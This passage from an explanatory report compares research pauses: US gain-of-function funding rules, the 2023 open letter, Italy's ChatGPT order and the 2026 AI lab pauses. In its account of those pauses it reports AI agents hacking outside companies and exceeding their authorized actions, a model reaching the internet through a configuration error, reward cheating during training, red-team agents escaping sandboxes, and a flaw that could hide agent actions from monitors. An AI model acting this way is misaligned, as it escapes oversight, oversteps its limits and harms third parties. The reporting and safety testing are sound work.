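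The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, ends federal funding for such research. It covers any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. It lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. An experiment falls under the funding ban if it could seriously harm society and is meant to produce one of these outcomes, does produce one, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. If an experiment only has the potential to produce one, a new independent body must first review it and make a recommendation to the funding agency.

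The scientist applying for funding makes the initial classification and must distinguish a substantial risk from a merely "non-trivial" one, which is how the policy defines "potential". Researchers who fail to recognize and report dangerous work that arises unexpectedly can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Cautious scientists will therefore avoid experiments close to the threshold, while ambitious ones have a reason to classify their work as harmless. To counter this, the policy allows the review body to audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year.

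Supporters of tighter control also worry about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out "too permissive" or "too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the response to future outbreaks. It would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training.

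The suspension provides some evidence for that complaint. About half of the 40 projects it stopped in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

Those projects remain on hold under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which keeps the suspension in place until agencies have published guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage gives agencies until January 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarized the policy on 17 November but mentioned neither the body nor the guidance. By then the suspension had lasted a year and a half, though it was meant to cover only 120 days.

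### Care, rivals and lasting effects

Control over funding can give laboratories more reason to be careful than to be fast. A laboratory that depends on federal grants would lose more from five years without them than it could gain from almost any single experiment. Because the penalty applies even if no accident happens, it can be smaller than a fine for harm and still deter violations, but someone has to detect them. The 1974 letter set no such penalty and worked because the pause was short and researchers gave up little by waiting.

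The weak point in both cases is competitors outside the rules. The 1974 moratorium reached everyone who could do the experiments, but the 1976 guidelines did not cover the new biotechnology companies. In gain-of-function research, some privately funded work has remained outside the rules for more than a decade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* says it is difficult to know how much.

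The 2026 policy narrows the gap by applying to a whole institution when it receives even one grant. A university that takes any federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field and report privately funded gain-of-function work every year. A company without federal funding is only strongly encouraged to comply, though it could lose eligibility for that funding later if it doesn't. The U.S. government concedes that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

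Funding the research also gives the regulator a conflict of interest, because it wants the research it polices to succeed. Biosafety advocates would prefer public oversight outside the funding department, which Reason (2025) says would take an act of Congress. The new review body only partly meets this demand, because the funding agencies set it up and keep the final decision.

The two pauses differ most in how long the resulting rules lasted. The recombinant DNA guidelines have lasted for almost 50 years, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and keeps the local committees. Only two of the paused projects were reviewed under the framework that followed the 2014 pause, and both were approved. The framework's successor never took effect, and the government then imposed another suspension. The scientists of 1974 could turn their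 worries into containment levels that a laboratory could meet, and then lower the levels as the evidence improved. Nobody has found an equally workable scale for experiments whose purpose is to learn how a pathogen becomes more dangerous.

### The precedents in AI governance

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, the site of the recombinant DNA conference. They drew up 23 principles but deferred no experiments. The institute's open letter of March 2023 named gain-of-function research among the technologies that humanity had already paused. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the American pause had applied only to federal funding and had ended five years earlier.

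Only a few organizations can do the most advanced AI work, as was true of biology in 1974. But they fund it from sales and investment, so no public funder can stop them by withholding grants. They also already sell products, whereas the moratorium on recombinant DNA came two years before Genentech was founded. The insulin race suggests that the same request to pause would have been much harder in 1978.

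The experiments were also easier to specify. A biologist knew before starting whether a plasmid would carry a tumour virus gene. An AI developer knows beforehand how much computing a training run will use, but often has to test the model afterwards to learn which dangerous abilities it has. AI also has no good equivalent of the weakened bacterium. Biologists could weaken their strain of *E. coli* and still study the gene inside it, but the general ability that makes a frontier model dangerous is also what customers pay for.

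The hazards of recombinant DNA turned out to be much smaller than its inventors had feared, so NIH could relax its rules before they delayed the new industry for long. The precedent is therefore a poor guide to whether competitors would keep to a pause if the evidence of danger grew during it.

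## Two stops in 2023: the open letter and Italy's order against ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their largest models. The letter was not binding, and no leading developer announced a pause. That same spring, Italy's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the product in Italy almost at once, and the block lasted four weeks.

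### What the signatories asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

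The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) says the proposed pause was not meant to halt AI research in general or products already on sale. It suggests setting the limit at some amount of computing, which most researchers accept as a rough measure of a model's power. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took, so outsiders could not have told which training runs exceeded the limit.

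Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* reports that some DeepMind engineers did too. The total eventually passed 30,000.

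The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. The biologists who asked for a moratorium in 1974 offered to postpone their own experiments, whereas most of the 2023 signatories were asking other people to stop. Some of them also stood to gain from a delay. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month, and it released its first model in November. This made the request easier for the leading companies to dismiss, though it is no reason to doubt Bengio, who had no rival model to sell.

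### What the leading developers did next

Google came closest to doing what the signatories had asked it not to do. In May 2023, it announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. It released the first versions in December and the largest in February 2024, and said the largest beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024, and made a similar claim for the strongest version of Claude 3.

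OpenAI's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the literal request for part of the six months, for its own reasons. It kept improving GPT-4 and released a faster and cheaper version in November.

### Criticisms and replies

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who opposed the pause, argued that only governments could make every laboratory stop, and that halting a technology they did not understand would be terrible policy. The organizers replied that the companies would probably like a pause too but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If so, this was the more hopeful kind of race, in which each firm is careful if its rival is. But such restraint depends on monitoring, and the letter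 provided for no inspector and no agreed measurement.

Critics also warned that a pause would help anyone who ignored it, including developers in other countries. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up, but it conceded that the policies it wanted would take longer than that. These answers are in tension, because a pause long enough for governments to write new rules might also be long enough for a rival to close the gap.

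The complaint that the signatories had no use for the six months is only partly fair, because they had asked for safety protocols. Six months was a realistic deadline for a first draft. Anthropic published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI published one in December. But both companies wrote their frameworks without pausing, and neither was the shared, independently audited protocol the signatories wanted.

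Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose paper on the risks of language models the letter cites, raised a different objection. They accused the signatories of dwelling on imagined future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. The organizers replied that they cared about both kinds of harm, and pointed to their support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. This answers the charge that they ignored present harms, but the pause itself would have left existing products such as ChatGPT online with the same faults.

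The organizers' other defence was that the letter had changed the public debate. Two days after its release, they cited more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and a call from UNESCO for governments to adopt its ethical guidelines on AI. They also mentioned a complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, but work on that complaint had probably begun before the letter appeared.

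In April 2023, a group of European Parliament members working on the AI Act answered the open letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for general-purpose models and called for an international summit. The final Act contains such rules, and Britain hosted a summit in November 2023.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the letter. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, but millions of people also started using ChatGPT in those months. European governments had been discussing general-purpose models since 2022. The letter most likely sped up a debate that ChatGPT had started and let politicians discuss a halt to training in public.

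### The order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It opened an investigation after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (Garante, 2024). On 30 March, its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT.

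*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order against ChatGPT. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data. It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models. ChatGPT gave false information about real people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The order rested on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data.

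OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine requirements, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before service could resume:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show users a privacy notice before they registered;
- let people object to the use of their data for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT;
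- correct false information about people, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

The other two requirements were a plan for real age verification, due by the end of May, and an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had added a form letting people across the EU refuse to have their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

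Several of these conditions concerned training data, but none required OpenAI to stop training, retrain a model or delete one. In practice, the order stopped the use of ChatGPT in Italy.

### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after the service returned. In November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach in March 2023, had started training without identifying a legal basis, had not informed people adequately and had not verified users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had never carried out the information campaign required in April 2023. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at almost 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

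On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company established in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it is established. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Italian authority formally opened the penalty case. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed, ruling that the authority should have handed the case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

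The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), calls the annulment a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That seems right as far as deterrence goes. Three years after the events, OpenAI had paid nothing, and nobody had ruled on whether its training was lawful.

### What the block cost Italian users

Economists treated the block as a natural experiment because it cut off ChatGPT in Italy but not in neighbouring countries. They mostly used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same dates.

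*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports the best-known but least reliable result, that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy's order. The study followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The 50 percent figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program) by users who named an employer or other organization. The chance of such a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 2.4 percent. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and the effect on releases disappeared after two days.

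*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), in a new version based on more than 36,000 users, found that Italy's order had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers did slightly better, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, while experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT gave beginners code with faults they could not recognize.

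*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion using data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Its return raised code reviews and discussion by 9.6 percent. The productivity gains went mainly to beginners, the group that had seemed better off without it.

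The time frame may explain part of the conflict. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared four days before the block with four days after it, while Bonabi and colleagues covered eight weeks before, the four weeks of the block and four weeks after. Beginners might benefit from losing ChatGPT as a distraction in the first week but miss its help by the third. Over four months, though, other differences between the countries have more chance to affect the result. A modest loss seems plausible, but not a loss of half.

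Many people also got around the block. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. They found that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100 on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9 percent over the week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. The studies therefore measure the effect of a partial block, and a complete one might have done more harm.

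Investors appear to have reacted more strongly. Shares in Italian companies with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the block, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of a working paper that compared them with similar European firms. The loss is surprisingly large for a four-week block on a chatbot that people could still reach. Part of it may reflect shareholders' fear of longer or wider restrictions.

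*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, also has evidence on how investors got their information. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. According to WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), that gap grew most for firms with few investors from abroad, where ChatGPT was still available.

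None of these studies estimates the value of the privacy Italians gained, so they cannot show whether the order did more good than harm. They also provide little evidence about the harm a pause in training would do, because the block took away a tool people were already using, whereas the pause proposed in March would have left them with GPT-4 and delayed its successors.

### Speed, rivals and what remained

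The letter did not change the incentives to move quickly, so a developer that stopped alone would have fallen behind Google. A government moratorium could have required all the American laboratories to stop at once, but no government imposed one. Some developers later paused voluntarily, and legislators have since proposed bills for a ban.

The Italian order did give OpenAI a commercial reason to respect privacy rules, but not to develop models more slowly. The company could not sell to users in Italy until it met the authority's conditions, which it did within 17 days. The conditions were easy to meet, since they mostly required notices, forms and a question about age. They did not limit how fast OpenAI could train models.

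The order named only OpenAI, but the GDPR also applies to its competitors. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023, after the Irish authority had asked for more information about its privacy safeguards. In January 2025, the Italian authority used its emergency power again, against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The 2026 judgment leaves room for further orders of this kind. The judge noted that any national authority may still take urgent provisional measures to protect people's rights. Under the GDPR, these measures can last up to three months. The authority in Rome can therefore still temporarily stop a product from a company with its European base in Dublin, but the Irish authority would normally impose any fine.

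## Pauses that AI developers imposed on themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI each included a conditional pause in the frameworks they published in late 2023, promising to stop if a model passed a danger threshold before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic later replaced its promise with a weaker one. Both companies then stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after accidents.

### A promise to stop at a threshold

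Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the containment levels of biology laboratories. Each AI Safety Level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until they were.

A promise like this can give a developer in a hurry a reason to invest in safety. In the two-firm race, care only slows a firm down. Under a conditional pause, however, a firm cannot train its next model until it has finished its safeguards, so hiring more safety researchers can help it move faster. Anthropic defended the policy on this ground in 2023. But the incentive works only if the firm expects to keep the promise, which it can rewrite whenever it likes.

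The policy was nearly tested in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model under the stricter safeguards of the next level, so it did not have to pause. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated attackers among its own staff. A company that writes its own standard can avoid a pause either by meeting the standard or by lowering it.

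OpenAI has a similar rule in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Since April 2025, the company has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

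### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals were doing, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now says it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", but only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

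Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs five months to finish its safeguards. Under the 2023 wording, it would have waited five months. Under the new wording, it waits three and may then carry on, and if it has no lead it need not wait at all. If every developer adopted this policy, at most one of them would ever have to wait, and only until the next one caught up. (The 2023 policy had an exception for rivals too, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.)

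Anthropic argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes from this argument in recalling how Anthropic rolled back its commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone.

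Critics replied that the company had withdrawn the pledge just as it was starting to matter. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak or rivals are far behind. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read a draft of the new policy. He told Time that he understood the change but took it as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

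If Gan's model is roughly right, Anthropic's argument is weaker than it sounds. In that model, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe, though by much less than a rule that applied to all labs would. A lone pause would make matters worse only if the careful lab's influence on its rivals, or the safety research it can do only at the frontier, would have reduced the risk by more than the pause does. This is possible, but Anthropic has not shown it.

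### The stops of 2026

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of its latest models | Agents attacked outside companies in July | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The July attack and the abilities of a new model | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic: training of some unreleased models | Unauthorized actions in security tests | Several weeks | Other training |
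| OpenAI: training and internal use of its frontier models | A model reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests of OpenAI's own defences |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in internal tests | Shelved in September | Work on later models |
| Anthropic: first training stage of its next model | A higher safety standard, no incident | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Smaller research projects |

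The first three stops followed incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got into outside companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) notes that both developers traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI stopped this kind of training in particular because the model may learn to earn the reward by cheating or causing damage.

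OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the July attack, the company had also stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then restored this work piece by piece. TechSpot (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say when the slowdown had begun or when the company would return to its normal pace.

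On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, was at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. It stopped the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra two days later.

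The threshold therefore had a limited effect. OpenAI decided which work was safe enough to continue, when the safeguards were good enough, and when to announce the rating, and it was also rewriting the framework. Both companies have now revised their rules in the year they came closest to having to obey them, though a revision may make a rule stricter, and OpenAI wants its framework to cover training more fully.

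On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks that summer. The pause may well have been under way when it made the earlier statement.

### The second OpenAI pause

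OpenAI paused again on 20 September, just over three weeks after restarting its largest training run under stronger safeguards. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that, shortly before, reports had emerged of OpenAI agents going beyond their tasks on US government websites.

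This time OpenAI also paused internal use of its frontier models and tested its own defences. Teams of agents tried to escape from their restricted environments and found ways to do so, some through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, cut off internet access and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Amodei had asked in 2023 what anyone would do with the time during a pause, and OpenAI's tests and repairs are an answer, though they do not show whether 11 days were enough.

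The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 23 October, so the public learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

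During the second pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a finished model protects users and costs the developer sales, but it does not prevent accidents inside the company if staff keep using the model. OpenAI continued the series, and by the end of November Diario TI had reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a high rating for its ability to improve AI.

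### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is different because it did not follow an accident. Anthropic had raised the standard it must meet before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Mynavi News (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to wait longer if the safeguards are still inadequate in January.

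Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. The wait also lets researchers study the new model before it has influenced its successor.

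The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and it has an exception. Once Anthropic has judged a model safe for internal use, staff may immediately use it for safety and security research. The exception is sensible, since a better model may also be better at finding flaws, but this research is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, a tool that detects cheating during training makes a model safer and may also make the training work better. The wait may also cause little extra delay if the company would have spent much of that time testing the model anyway.

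Diario TI reports that Amodei presents all these voluntary steps as experiments and does not commit to them permanently. They are therefore weaker promises than the 2023 pledge, but the delay does more in practice than that pledge did, because Anthropic never announced a stop under it.

### Who could check

Outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts of when each stop began, what it covered and when it ended. The delay to Anthropic's next model is especially hard to check, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have been ready to start. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses. But he told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", whereas the companies had offered only "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

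In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are independent assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They could check whether a training run had stopped. Anthropic committed to admitting them and has since begun working with some.

Outside evaluators' access has limits, however. According to Diario TI, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company was using its own AI, but Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. A developer can have an honest motive for withholding evidence, such as protecting trade secrets. But a rival deciding whether to match a pause would then need to trust an evaluator who had not seen all the evidence.

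### What the stops cost and what rivals did

Neither company has said how much its pauses cost, though OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research." Experts told Fortune that investigating the July attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, but that expense would have arisen without a pause. The lasting expense is the new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's systems are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

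This monitoring and the stronger barriers between OpenAI's experiments and the internet outlast the pause. They make later training safer but more expensive, which gives an advantage to a rival that does without them. The safeguards from the summer failed to prevent the September incident, so it is hard to say how much safer the extra spending has made training.

During OpenAI's 11-day stop, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies must have done most of the work beforehand, but neither held its model back to match OpenAI. Anthropic's launch came ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. He had added that pacing does not mean halting progress, so the launch is consistent with his call, but it also shows how little a rival can infer from such a call. When Astra came out in September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored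 it level with OpenAI's previous model on its general index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind a new model from Meta, as Willison notes. Astra was far better than its predecessor at cybersecurity tasks, and two lost weeks are unlikely to explain its ranking.

How much ground a company loses by pausing alone depends on how many competitors are close behind. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are a few months apart and that they lead Chinese models by roughly six to twelve months. If the nearest American rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. In a forum debate, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, participants disagreed about which companies were close enough to take advantage. One doubted that xAI was close enough, since it sold much of its computing power to Anthropic, and thought Elon Musk might even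 cooperate with a serious pause.

### Does good practice spread?

Amodei calls his answer to the problem of rivals a race to the top. If Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, other companies may copy it to avoid losing recruits or customers. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that they can adopt and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. By this reasoning, Anthropic can reduce the total risk by taking part in a race that it considers dangerous.

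Some events of 2026 support him. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI did the same, and a White House accord with the leading companies recommended similar steps. Employees also have influence. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior safety and ethics staff had recently left.

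But Anthropic was arguing in August that it did not need to pause, so OpenAI was not following its example. OpenAI's staff may have pushed their company towards caution without help from a more careful competitor.

The two-firm table suggests that a safety practice will spread if the recruits and customers it attracts are worth as much to a firm as the speed penalty that would make care worthwhile. Publishing a safety policy or admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, so a modest gain in reputation can justify it. Safety policies spread after 2023, but the unconditional pledge to pause did not spread in the same way, and Anthropic abandoned its own pledge because it expected rivals to keep going.

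Amodei acknowledges that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, being ahead "also accelerates the field". Competitors who chase Anthropic have to match its speed as well as its safety practices. Sceptics add that better safety practices don't justify the extra speed if even Anthropic's standards are too low for the models it is building. They also point to his admission that a company can set an example from behind, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could slow down, keep much of its influence and put less pressure on everyone else.

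METR's finding about Anthropic's speed strengthens their case. If a company doubled its pace from one year to the next, it could lose six full weeks of work and still make about 77 percent more progress than in the first year. Anthropic will lose less than that because its smaller projects continue. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's lead made its rivals faster, but anyone who defends the lead as a way to spread caution has to show that the added caution outweighs the added speed. The practices that have spread so far are mostly the inexpensive ones.

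## Ethics review at NeurIPS and Stanford

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when their pauses would begin and end. Ethics review gives some of that judgement to people outside the project. The idea comes from medicine, where a review board can forbid a study that would endanger the people taking part. AI conferences, universities and companies have tried versions of it, most of which give reviewers much weaker powers.

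### Why research ethics boards leave most AI work alone

In 1972, Americans learned that government doctors had spent 40 years withholding treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required institutions receiving federal money for research on human subjects to have institutional review boards (IRBs). An IRB examines a study before it starts and can approve it, reject it or demand changes. A university that ignores its board can lose federal funding. The Food and Drug Administration also requires IRB review for trials of new drugs, regardless of who funds the trials.

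Most AI research falls outside IRB review. An IRB protects living people whom researchers experiment on or whose identifiable private data they use, and training a language model on public web pages usually involves neither. Even when a study has human subjects, the board assesses only the effects on them, as Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* explains. Under federal rules, boards should disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. For example, a board would check that the volunteers who rate a chatbot's answers had consented, but not whether the chatbot could help someone plan an attack.

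Private companies often don't need an ethics review board. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to study their moods. Cornell University's board concluded that it did not have to review the Cornell researchers' work on the study, because they had seen only the results.

### The impact statements of 2020

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a leading machine learning conference. Publishing there helps a researcher's career, so the organizers have some influence over what authors do. In 2020, they required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

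The rules were unclear about the consequences of a bad statement. The conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Technical reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers to examine.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read the statements from accepted papers in random order and sorted their contents into themes, stopping after 300, when further statements were adding little. Efficiency was the most common kind of impact, appearing in 30 percent of the statements, followed by bias (24 percent), robustness and reliability (21 percent) and privacy (19 percent). Ten percent discussed the environment and 6 percent discussed jobs. These percentages cover benefits as well as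 harms. Authors usually presented efficiency as a benefit, and a statement counted under privacy whether the method threatened privacy or protected it.

Some authors described only benefits, and a few declared that their work had no negative effects. Others discussed only what their method would do for the research field. About a quarter said who should act to prevent harm, and a tenth said when the effects might arrive, rarely more precisely than "immediate" or "long-term". Nanayakkara and colleagues list eleven kinds of impact, none of which concerns catastrophes, though some authors warned of military or criminal use.

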